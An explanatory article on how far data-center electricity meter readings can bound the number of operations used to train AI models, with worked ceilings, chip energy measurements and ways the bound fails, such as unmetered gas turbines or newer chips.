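# What electricity use can and cannot show about how much computing was done

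## From a meter reading to a count of operations

To train an AI model, thousands of specialised chips in a data center perform arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, for weeks or months. Governments have begun to use the number of these operations to decide which models need oversight. The developer usually supplies that number. An outside party who wants to check it, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, has few sources of information that the developer does not control. Electricity use is one of them, since every operation takes some energy and a meter on the supply line records how much the data center draws. The outside party, known in the literature as the verifier, has to work out how far a meter reading can confirm or contradict the developer's figure.

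### Why the number matters

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The plural, FLOPs, means the number of operations, not the number per second.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class of models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, a one followed by 25 zeros (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The study puts the training of Llama 3.1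 405B, a large language model from Meta, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the copy in the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law also directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

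Some researchers have also proposed agreements between states to cap training. One test case in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is an agreement that no training run may exceed a fixed amount of computing. A government would then report the figure, and it would have the means, and possibly a strong motive, to hide a violation.

### How developers arrive at the figure

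The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × rated peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the rated peak that the chips achieve. For language models the usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires divided by the rated peak. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. An outsider who knew exactly the number of chips, their type and the dates of a run would therefore still be uncertain about the number of operations by a factor of three.

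The Commission's other method estimates training compute from the model itself. For many language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on).

Developers may use either method, or a different one, provided that the result is accurate to within 30% in their own "best judgement". Erben and colleagues warn that a developer can still report too low a number, or not report a training run at all. To catch under-reporting, they suggest that the regulator compare several estimates, including one that it derives from the energy used in training. Honest estimates by the two standard methods can differ by a factor of two, so only a gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence of a violation. They concede that the developer would supply the inputs to all of these estimates,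 and that a developer willing to falsify one input can falsify the others to match. A meter that the verifier owns and trusts would at least provide one of those inputs independently of the developer.

### Proposals to use energy for verification

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting violations. A state could obtain data about another country's grid through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. They argue that a reasonably accurate total for a data center's energy use should allow "a reasonable approximation" of the number of FLOPs completed there. They add that such a coarse measurement may reveal only large violations, and that the conversion from energy to FLOPs needs further research.

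*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the power meter a narrower role. It separates the computing that an operator declares to the verifier from any that the operator does not declare. The verifier first tests whether the declared work is genuine, for example by re-running parts of it on trusted machines. It then checks whether that work adds up to the total expected from the readings of power meters and similar sensors. Such sensors are attractive partly because inspectors could add them to existing data centers without replacing the chips. However, Baker and colleagues list several open problems, including how to predict the power draw of a given workload on given machines.

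Scher and Thiergart describe a similar form of bookkeeping, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They doubt that power consumption alone would reveal what kind of work the chips were doing if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study the amount of work rather than the kind in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They start from the idea that power is the physical signal most directly linked to computation, since every operation uses energy.

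### Energy, power and operations

Power is the rate at which a facility draws energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour. Meter readings for large data centers reach gigawatt-hours (GWh), each of which is a million kilowatt-hours.

Not all of this energy reaches a chip. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy entering the facility divided by the energy reaching the computing equipment, so it cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.25, 80 of every 100 joules reach the equipment, and the rest goes to cooling, power conversion and the building.

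Energy per operation is the energy used by one arithmetic operation, usually given in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The average energy per operation is total energy divided by total operations, so it includes a share of the energy the chip would have used while idle. The marginal energy per operation excludes idle energy and counts only the extra energy that one more operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues measured both on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-center chip, and found that the average was about one and a half times the marginal figure.

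Energy per operation also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number (32, 16, 8 or 4). Operations on numbers with fewer bits use less energy. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its format, so two training runs with the same reported total can use very different amounts of electricity.

Regulators count only some of the operations a chip performs. Hardware operations are everything the chip executes, useful or not, and all of them use energy. Training compute is the part that a law or agreement attributes to a particular model. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count operations used to evaluate a finished model, run experiments that fail, or train a separate "parent" model from which the new one learns. They may also leave out the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results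 that a chip needs again later in a training step. To save memory, developers often have the chip discard activations and recalculate them. All of this excluded work adds to the electricity use of the site where it takes place.

A meter reading can also leave out part of a model's training compute. Developers must include the operations used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they later threw away. If they generated the data at a different site, the meter at the training site did not record the electricity those operations used. A meter reading is therefore evidence about the hardware operations of one facility, and the verifier needs other records to work out the training compute of one model.

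### The basic equation

The following relation connects the meter to the count:

metered energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead energy

Overhead energy is energy use that does not depend on the number of operations, such as the chips' idle draw, current that leaks through their circuits, and the energy used by fans, cooling and power conversion. The division is not exact, because cooling systems use more energy when chips do. Kimpson and colleagues count cooling as overhead, and treat overhead as a varying quantity that the verifier knows only within a range.

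They derive the relation from the physics of a chip. Its circuits use energy when they switch between 0 and 1, and the power this takes is proportional to the amount of circuitry that switches at each tick of the clock, the square of the supply voltage, and the clock frequency. Dividing this power by the number of operations per second cancels the clock frequency and gives an energy per operation that depends on the voltage, the number format, the values of the numbers, and the distance data must travel to reach the arithmetic circuits. At any moment, power equals energy per operation times operations per second, plus overhead power. Adding this up over the metering period gives the equation above. The energy per operation in that equation is an average over all the operations performed. It is a marginal figure, which excludes idle power because idle power has its own term.

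The verifier knows only the meter reading. The operator chooses the number format, the data, the voltage and the idle state of the machines, and a meter outside the chips cannot separate the effects of these choices. A run with half as many operations, each using twice as much energy, produces the same reading. Kimpson and colleagues say that the relation has no inverse, because a workload determines a power reading but many workloads could produce the same reading.

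It is still possible to ask for the largest and the smallest number of operations consistent with a reading. Rearranging the equation gives

operations = (metered energy − overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation

The estimated number of operations is highest when overhead is zero, the lowest it can be, and each operation uses the least energy possible on the given hardware. Dividing the metered energy by that minimum energy per operation therefore gives an upper limit on how many operations the facility could have performed.

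The minimum number of operations consistent with a meter reading alone is zero. The energy per operation has no upper limit, because an operator can always do the same arithmetic more wastefully. More importantly, overhead can account for the entire reading. A warehouse full of electric heaters could draw as much power as a data center and perform no operations. Kimpson and colleagues accept this limitation, assuming in their analysis that the declared work really ran and noting that a power meter cannot confirm it.

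### Bounds and estimates

Ceilings and floors are bounds, which are different from estimates. Suppose a meter records 100 joules and each operation on the machine uses at least 2 joules (real operations need far less, but the arithmetic is the same). The ceiling is 50 operations. Now suppose that, in normal use, the machine uses 20 joules on overhead and 4 joules on each operation. An analyst would reasonably estimate that it performed 20 operations. That may well be the best guess, but the true number could be 45 if the operator ran the machine unusually efficiently, or 3 if it sat idle for most of the period.

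The "reasonable approximation" of Wasil and colleagues and the energy-based cross-check that Erben and colleagues suggest are both estimates in this sense. Such estimates are useful when the operator is honest, since they can expose mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. They are much weaker against an operator who wants to mislead, because they assume typical conditions and the operator controls those conditions. A ceiling does not depend on the operator's good faith in this way, but the verifier must be right about the lowest energy per operation and about whether the meter reading is complete.

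### An example site

A meter at the point where electricity enters a data center might record 216 GWh over 90 days. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the mean draw is 100 megawatts. One GWh is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so the total is about 7.8 × 10^14 joules. Ninety days is a realistic length for a large training run, since Erben and colleagues put the usual duration for leading models at two to four months.

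The 7.8 × 10^14 joules include all electricity used on the site, for cooling, idle chips, evaluations and abandoned experiments as well as any training that the developer reported. The mean of 100 megawatts also does not show how the draw varied. A site that drew a steady 100 megawatts and one that spent half its time at 150 and half at 50 would both use 216 GWh over the period.

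## Setting the ceiling

The ceiling is the largest number of operations that the metered energy could have powered. A verifier can calculate it in five steps:

1. Fix the site and the period, with one meter reading at the start and another at the end.
2. Take all the energy that the meter recorded between the two readings, whatever the operator says it was for.
3. Set the PUE to 1, as if every joule reached the computing equipment. If there is proof that the PUE was at least some higher value, divide the energy by that value.
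4. Choose the lowest credible energy per operation for any chip that could be on the site.
5. Divide the energy by that figure.

The result is an upper limit on the operations performed by all the hardware at the site during the period. Any compute used to train a model there is part of that total, so it can't exceed the same limit. If the training run began before the first meter reading or used a second data center, the verifier must add together the ceilings for each site and period. The calculation assumes that all the site's energy passes through the meter.

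The ceiling is only useful if the true number cannot exceed it, so when the verifier is unsure of a value, the safe choice is the one that gives more operations. If the operator says that a third of the electricity went to answering customers' requests, the verifier does not subtract that third without separate evidence. Claims about cooling also need separate evidence, because an operator who wants to hide extra computing has a reason to overstate the energy used for cooling. Proof of a higher PUE would have to come from something like the verifier's own meters on the cooling plant.

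Small errors that lower the ceiling add up. Suppose the verifier accepts a reported PUE of 1.25 when the true value is 1.1, and also sets the energy per operation 10% too high. The ceiling is then 20% too low. The verifier might clear a site that had passed a threshold, or wrongly accuse an operator of claiming more work than the electricity allowed. A ceiling that is too high lets more violations go unnoticed, but it does not lead the verifier to a false conclusion.

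### Two valid formulas and one false one

There are two ways to do the division. One uses the average energy per operation, which already includes a share of the idle power:

ceiling = metered energy ÷ lowest average energy per operation

The other subtracts overhead and then uses the marginal energy per operation, which leaves idle power out:

ceiling = (metered energy − lowest possible overhead) ÷ lowest marginal energy per operation

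A verifier who subtracts the overhead and then divides by the average energy per operation gets a ceiling that is too low, because the average already includes the overhead. Suppose a small machine uses 20 joules on overhead during the metering period, whatever it does, plus 2 joules for each operation. At full speed it performs 40 operations in the period and uses 20 + 80 = 100 joules, so its lowest average is 2.5 joules per operation. The average formula gives 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 operations, and the marginal formula gives (100 − 20) ÷ 2 = 40. Mixing the two gives (100 − 20) ÷ 2.5 = 32, which is 8 fewer operations than the machine performed.

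When the machine is partly idle, the marginal formula gives the lower ceiling. If the meter shows 60 joules, the average formula gives a ceiling of 24 operations and the marginal formula gives 20. Both are valid, so the verifier can use the lower one. However, the marginal formula requires the verifier to know the least overhead the site could have had, and chips have no overhead while they are switched off. Without evidence that the chips stayed on, the safe value for the overhead is zero.

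Dividing by a proven PUE does not cause the same double counting, as long as the average energy per operation was measured at the chip. That average includes the chip's idle power but not the building's cooling, so the calculation removes each joule of overhead only once.

### What determines the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues break the energy per operation down into four factors, which multiply together:

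energy per operation ≈ number format × operand activity × data movement × voltage²

The number format matters because wider numbers need more circuitry. *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours* (Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl, 2026), a lecture on the energy use of AI chips, gives figures for the arithmetic circuits alone on the 7-nanometre manufacturing process used for the A100. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 1.31 pJ, two 16-bit numbers 0.34 pJ, and two 8-bit integers 0.07 pJ.

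Operands are the numbers that a chip multiplies and adds. If the operands in repeated multiplications are all zeros, few bits flip between 0 and 1, so each multiplication uses less energy than it would with varied operands.

Moving data can take far more energy than the arithmetic. For the same 7-nanometre process, Fröning and colleagues give 7.5 pJ for reading 64 bits from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, and 250 to 450 pJ for reading them from the chip's main memory. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of AI training, uses each number many times after fetching it, so the energy per operation can still be low.

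The last factor is the supply voltage. The energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues note that modern AI chips run at about 1 volt and can vary this by roughly 10% either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

To set a ceiling, the verifier has to assume the conditions that use the least energy per operation: the narrowest number format the chip supports, operands that flip few bits, data that stays close to the arithmetic circuits, and the lowest workable voltage.

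### Measurements on an A100

To measure how much these factors change the result in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on one A100 under 60 conditions, combining five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of operands. The formats ranged from 32-bit floating-point numbers down to 8-bit integers. In one memory arrangement, the chip reused a single set of data that mostly fitted in its on-chip memory. In the other, it rotated through eight sets, so it had to keep fetching data from main memory. The operands ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard pattern, which makes every bit of an incoming number differ from the same bit of the previous number.

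The researchers calculated the number of operations in each matrix multiplication from the size of the matrices instead of estimating it. They then divided the energy recorded by the chip's counter by this number. The average energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ, for 8-bit integers that were all zeros, to 19.5 pJ, for 32-bit numbers in the checkerboard pattern. The same chip could therefore perform about 25 times as many operations on the same energy in the first condition as in the second.

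They then estimated the effect of each factor separately, by comparing the most and least expensive conditions while holding the other factors fixed:

| Factor | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | measured |
| Operand values | 1.88 | measured |
| Data movement | 1.04 | measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 | assumed |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference in energy per operation between the least and most energy-intensive conditions. Data movement had little effect because this kind of calculation reuses its data heavily. The researchers expect it to matter much more for work that spends its time waiting for memory. That would raise the energy per operation, so a ceiling on the amount of computing would still hold.

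The missing voltage measurement is more serious. The computing service that hosted the A100 did not let the researchers set the chip's clock speed, on which its voltage depends, and the clock stayed within about 3% of the same speed in all 60 tests. The 0.786 pJ figure is the lowest average they observed, and an operator who controls the clock might get below it.

A separate experiment measured the marginal energy per operation. In each ten-second window, the chip did a fixed amount of 16-bit work, then a varying number of additional multiplications on zeros, and then sat idle until the window ended. Energy rose linearly with the number of additional operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. Dividing total energy by total operations for the same multiplications gave results 0.26 and 0.39 pJ higher, respectively, because the average includes idle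 power.

The false ceiling can be a third too low. The researchers' fastest 8-bit speed was about 308 trillion operations per second. At 0.53 pJ of marginal energy and 0.26 pJ of idle energy per operation, a chip running at that speed draws about 243 watts, of which 80 are overhead. Subtracting the 80 watts and dividing the rest by the average of 0.79 pJ per operation gives about 206 trillion operations per second.

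The researchers also measured the A100's idle power draw. It ranged from 62.9 watts, before any program had started using the chip, to 96.2 watts, immediately after a heavy workload. A verifier applying the marginal formula to a site full of A100s could subtract at most 62.9 watts per chip, and only with evidence that the chip was on.

The lowest figures may be irrelevant to a real violation, because multiplying zeros does not train anything. Kimpson and colleagues found some support for this when they tested a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, with weights from a trained model and real text as input. Although most of the arithmetic used 8-bit integers, the marginal energy was 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per operation, depending on the shape of the block, which is about five to six times the figure for zeros. A ceiling calculated from those values would be much lower. However,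 the researchers tested only two configurations and do not claim that all useful computing needs this much energy. The lower ceiling would therefore apply only to work that resembles the test, and an operator could look for useful work that needs less energy per operation.

### Rated power divided by rated speed

Few chips have been measured this way. The obvious substitute is the maker's datasheet, which lists the chip's maximum power and its peak speed in each format. Dividing watts by trillions of operations per second gives the energy per operation in picojoules (pJ). For the A100, Fröning and colleagues divide 400 watts by 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and get 1.28 pJ.

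The lowest 16-bit figure that Kimpson and colleagues measured on the A100 was 1.10 pJ per operation, about 14% less than the datasheet figure. If the example site contained A100s, the datasheet figure would give a ceiling of 6.1 × 10^26 operations, which would be too low because the same energy could power 7.1 × 10^26 operations at the measured figure.

Maximum power and peak speed are separate limits. The maximum power has to cover demanding workloads, and a chip working on easy data can run fast without reaching it. The fastest 16-bit speed in the tests was about 247 trillion operations per second, which at 1.10 pJ per operation would need only about 270 watts.

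With 8-bit integers, the error was in the opposite direction, and the datasheet figure of 0.64 pJ is below the lowest measured average of 0.786 pJ. The test program reached only about half of the rated 8-bit speed, so each operation's share of the idle energy was larger than it would have been at full speed. A better program might have come closer to the datasheet figure or gone below it. The verifier should therefore start from the lower figure when both are available, though neither is a proven minimum.

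Makers also often quote speeds that count operations the chip skips. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, a feature known as sparsity. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a university computing service, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the speed is half as high without it. The ceiling for operations the chip actually executes is therefore about 989 trillion per second.

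The same correction applies to Blackwell Ultra, an enhanced version of Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. NVIDIA gives 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 5,000 trillion per chip. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip list that as the speed with sparsity and 2,500 trillion as the speed without it, at a maximum power of 1,400 watts. For 4-bit numbers, NVIDIA gives a speed of 15,000 trillion without sparsity.

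NVIDIA's page for Rubin, its newest generation, lists speeds without sparsity for 16-bit and 8-bit work and for 4-bit training, but not maximum power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that the company raised maximum power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts per chip. It also gives a higher memory speed than NVIDIA now lists, so the reported power and published speeds in the table may belong to different versions of the chip.

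| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 1.28 pJ | 0.64 pJ | – |
| H100 | 700 W | 0.71 pJ | 0.35 pJ | – |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1,400 W | 0.56 pJ | 0.28 pJ | 0.093 pJ |
| Rubin, at the lower reported power | 1,800 W | 0.45 pJ | 0.10 pJ | 0.051 pJ |
| Rubin, at the higher reported power | 2,300 W | 0.58 pJ | 0.13 pJ | 0.066 pJ |

*Maximum power divided by peak speed without sparsity. The 8-bit figures are for integers on the A100 and for floating-point numbers on the later chips.*

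Lockwood gives Blackwell Ultra's speed as 5,000 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 165 trillion for 8-bit integers. A verifier who used the integer speed for floating-point work would overestimate the energy per operation about thirtyfold.

Number format affects the figure more than the chip's age does. At 16 bits, moving from an H100 to a Rubin reduces the figure by between a fifth and a third. Moving from 16 bits to 4 bits on the same Rubin reduces it almost ninefold. Unless the verifier can confirm the format, a ceiling has to use the lowest figure in the chip's row. Kimpson and colleagues consider it highly likely that anyone secretly training a frontier model would use a 16-bit format, and they do not regard training with 8-bit integers as a realistic route to such a model. But NVIDIA lists 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point speeds for Rubin under training.

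NVIDIA also describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. It rates the site at 160 × 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits, 700 × 10^18 at 8 bits and 1,400 × 10^18 for 4-bit training. If the 100 megawatts cover everything on the site, the energy used is 0.63, 0.14 and 0.071 pJ per operation, respectively. These figures are higher than those for the chip alone at either reported power, as expected, because they include the energy for other processors, networking and possibly cooling. Each Rubin chip's share of the supply is 2,500 watts. A chip drawing the full 2,300 watts would leave only 200 watts for everything else, which suggests that the chips at such a site would normally run below that level.

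### When the hardware is unknown

If the verifier does not know which chips are on the site, or suspects that the operator has a more efficient chip than any on the market, it can set a more cautious ceiling by counting only the energy used by the arithmetic circuits and ignoring everything else a working chip must do.

Most AI arithmetic consists of a multiplication followed by an addition. According to Fröning and colleagues, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication on the 7-nanometre process takes 0.34 pJ and an addition takes 0.16 pJ. The average is 0.25 pJ per operation, compared with about 0.04 pJ for 8-bit integers. Both averages are well below every figure in the table for the same number of bits, because they leave out the energy used to fetch the numbers, run the clock and keep the chip switched on. For the example site, they would give ceilings of about 3.1 × 10^27 operations at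 16 bits and 2.0 × 10^28 at 8 bits.

These figures are a practical backstop and can become outdated. The energy for a 16-bit multiplication fell from 1.1 pJ on a 45-nanometre process in 2014 to 0.34 pJ on the 7-nanometre process in 2021. Manufacturing has advanced since then, and narrower number formats need even less energy, so a verifier would have to revise the backstop as new circuits appear.

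Physics sets a permanent limit on computing per joule, but it is too high to be useful here. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, tens of millions of times less than the 0.25 pJ of a 16-bit operation. Even allowing for the many bits that each operation erases, a ceiling based on this limit alone would be far above what any real data center could reach.

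### The ceiling for the example site

Suppose that the verifier has inspected the example site and found only H100s. The meter recorded 216 GWh, or 7.8 × 10^14 joules, over 90 days. With no proof of a higher PUE, the verifier sets it to 1. At 16 bits, the energy per operation from the datasheet is 700 watts ÷ 989 trillion operations per second, or 0.71 pJ, which gives

7.8 × 10^14 joules ÷ 0.71 × 10^−12 joules per operation ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 operations

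At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast for the same rated power, so the ceiling doubles to 2.2 × 10^27.

The result assumes that the site's entire supply went to about 143,000 H100s running at peak speed for 90 days, with nothing left for cooling, networking or other equipment. No real site runs like this, so the true number will normally be far lower. If the verifier could prove that the PUE was never below 1.1, the 16-bit ceiling would fall to about 1.0 × 10^27, a small reduction for a good deal of extra inspection. Confirming that the work used 16-bit numbers would halve the ceiling.

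### The minimum energy of a threshold

The same calculation works in reverse. Multiplying a threshold by the lowest energy per operation gives the least energy with which anyone could reach it on the assumed hardware. For 10^26 operations on H100s at 16 bits:

10^26 × 0.71 × 10^−12 joules ≈ 7.1 × 10^13 joules ≈ 19.7 GWh

The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of this, so the minimum energy needed to reach it is about 2 GWh. If a site used less than the minimum during a period, it did not perform that many operations in that time. Using more does not prove that it did, because the energy could have gone elsewhere.

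The minimum depends heavily on the hardware and the format. The next table gives the minimum for 10^26 operations and the ceiling for the example site. For Rubin, it uses the lower reported power because that allows more operations.

| Chip and format | Ceiling for 216 GWh | Minimum energy for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^27 | 19.7 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^27 | 9.8 GWh |
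| Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^27 | 15.6 GWh |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^27 | 7.8 GWh |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^27 | 2.6 GWh |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^27 | 12.5 GWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^27 | 2.9 GWh |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1.4 GWh |

The example site used 11 times the 19.7 GWh minimum for 10^26 operations on H100s at 16 bits. At its mean draw of 100 megawatts, it passed that minimum after a little over eight days and passed 2 GWh in less than one. A meter reading could rule out 10^26 operations at 16 bits only if a site of H100s averaged less than about 9 megawatts over the 90 days. With Rubin chips and 4-bit numbers, the limit would be about 0.7 megawatts.

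These numbers are based on rated power and speed, so they need a margin. On the A100, the lowest measured energy per 16-bit operation was 14% below the datasheet figure. If the H100 had the same gap, the site's 16-bit ceiling would rise from 1.1 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and the minimum energy for 10^26 operations would fall from 19.7 to 16.9 GWh.

Lower voltage could widen the gap. NVIDIA describes the H100's 700-watt maximum as configurable, so an operator can run the chip slower and at lower power. Fröning and colleagues ran single layers of language models on an A30, a smaller chip from the same generation as the A100, at clock speeds from 210 to 1,440 megahertz. The energy per layer was usually lowest at an intermediate speed, because high speeds need a higher voltage and at low speeds the work takes so long that idle power adds up. For a layer the size of those in GPT-3, a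 model with 175 billion parameters, the average energy per operation fell 16%, from 1.59 pJ at the top speed to 1.34 pJ at 555 megahertz. Across the models they compared, the most energy-efficient setting used 5% to 31% less energy than the fastest.

These savings are smaller than the factor of 1.5 that Kimpson and colleagues assume for voltage, partly because slowing the chip adds idle energy to each operation. The marginal formula excludes idle energy, so a verifier who uses it should allow for the full factor. Applying both the 14% gap and the factor of 1.5 to the H100 would put the example site's ceiling at 1.9 × 10^27 operations and the minimum energy for 10^26 operations at about 11 GWh. Without measurements on the H100 itself, a verifier could reasonably go slightly further and halve the datasheet figure, which gives 2.2 × 10^27 operations and 9.8 GWh at 16 bits.

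A verifier could justify a smaller margin by testing chips of the same model over their full range of voltages, with the operands and formats that use the least energy. The verifier would not need to test every chip on the site. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2% to 3%.

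## When the ceiling is wrong

A safety margin covers uncertainty about how efficiently the operator runs chips of a known model. The ceiling also depends on four assumptions: all the site's electricity passes through the meter, no chip there uses less energy per operation than the verifier's figure, the work in question took place at that site, and the calculation counts operations the way the law does. If any of these is false, the true number of operations can exceed the ceiling, and the error can be much larger than the uncertainty the margin covers.

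### Electricity that bypasses the meter

A utility's meter records only the electricity the utility delivers. A site with its own gas turbines or solar panels can use more than that, which makes the calculated ceiling too low in the same proportion. If the meter records half the energy the site uses, the correct ceiling is twice the calculated one.

The gap can be very large. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by an energy-data firm, Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-May 2026, although it housed roughly 550,000 NVIDIA chips. All its electricity came from gas turbines at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Scientific American's *The data center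 backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. A ceiling based on utility bills would have been zero. (The lawsuits over the plant concern pollution and noise, not hidden computing.)

Cleanview estimates that the older Colossus 1 can draw 300 megawatts from the grid and 198 from its own turbines. With both at full output, a utility meter would miss about 40% of the energy. Another company is building a 100-megawatt solar project on the same site.

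At the example site, an extra 50 megawatts from unmetered turbines would add 108 GWh over the 90 days and raise the 16-bit ceiling for H100s from 1.1 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations. The Southaven plant at full capacity would add 3,834 GWh, nearly 18 times what the meter recorded. A verifier who knows only the turbines' capacity has to assume they all ran at full power, though they rarely do.

Batteries matter less, because they only store energy. Over a long period, they can add no more than the charge they held at the first meter reading. Colossus 1's batteries can deliver about 120 megawatts. If they could do so for four hours, they would hold 0.48 GWh, or 0.2% of the example site's total. But if an unmetered turbine recharges them, the verifier has to count the turbine's output.

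Large turbines are easy to detect because they are noisy, burn a lot of fuel and show up in satellite images, but they are harder to count. SpaceXAI said in January that it was running 27 turbines for Colossus 2, and a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) alleged the same number in April. Scientific American reports that Mississippi's regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. At an average of about 22 megawatts per turbine, the gap between the two May counts amounts to nearly 290 megawatts, almost three times the example site's mean draw. The counts may come from different days, but a safe ceiling would have to use the higher one.

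A verifier also has to look beyond the data center. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, points out that a picture of Colossus 2 shows neither a substation nor turbines.

Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting a site for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the meter reading with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. Heat is a useful check because almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, whatever its source. Another option is to meter the power distribution units, which feed the servers. Meters there record energy from the grid, turbines and batteries, but not the energy used to cool the building. This costs more, because a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas metering inside it takes many more devices, each of which needs protection against tampering.

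### Newer chips than the verifier assumed

The ceiling for the example site assumed that inspectors had found only H100s. If some of the energy went to newer chips, the verifier has to calculate a ceiling for each type and add them:

ceiling = energy used by older chips ÷ their energy per operation + energy used by newer chips ÷ their energy per operation

The next table applies this to a mixture of H100s and Rubins, using the datasheet figures from the previous section and the lower reported power for Rubin.

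| Share of energy used by Rubins | Ceiling, 16-bit work only | Ceiling, any format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^27 | 8.7 × 10^27 |
| All | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

*Ceilings for 216 GWh. "Any format" assumes 8-bit work on the H100s and 4-bit work on the Rubins.*

If the verifier can confirm that all the work used 16-bit numbers, a few newer chips barely raise the ceiling. Otherwise, Rubins using a tenth of the energy would raise it by almost 60%, because a Rubin doing 4-bit work performs nearly seven times as many operations per joule as an H100 doing 8-bit work.

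Random inspection can limit this error. If Rubins used a tenth of the site's energy, there would be about 5,600 of them at 1,800 watts each, alongside about 129,000 H100s at full power. A verifier who picked 100 chips at random would have about a 1.4% chance of missing every Rubin. If Rubins used only 1% of the energy, there would be about 560 of them and the sample would probably miss them all, but the ceiling would be only about 6% too low. The sample has to be drawn from every chip on the site, including any in rooms the operator has not listed. The results also apply only to the day of the visit, so the verifier has to repeat the inspection or seal the equipment.

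Identifying a chip is not enough if its datasheet is wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker could collude with the operator, especially if both are in the same country. To estimate a chip's true peak speed, they suggest comparing it with known reference chips or, for more precision, removing its layers one at a time and scanning the circuits. The verifier would still have to measure the chip's power draw. A test job shows only the chip's efficiency on that job, but the ceiling depends on its highest possible efficiency.

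The clearest sign of an unknown chip would be proof that the site had performed more operations than the ceiling allows. An unmetered electricity supply would produce the same evidence, so the verifier would have to investigate both possibilities. If the hardware remains uncertain, the verifier can use the backstop based on arithmetic circuits alone.

### Work done at other sites

A ceiling calculated from one site's meter leaves out computing done elsewhere. Suppose two sites with H100s each use 12 GWh during a training run. At 16 bits, each site has a ceiling of 6.1 × 10^25 operations, so neither alone could have reached California's threshold of 10^26. If the run used both sites, its ceiling is the sum, 1.2 × 10^26, so it may have passed the threshold. If a run were spread evenly over five sites, the ceiling for one site would be a fifth of the ceiling for the whole run.

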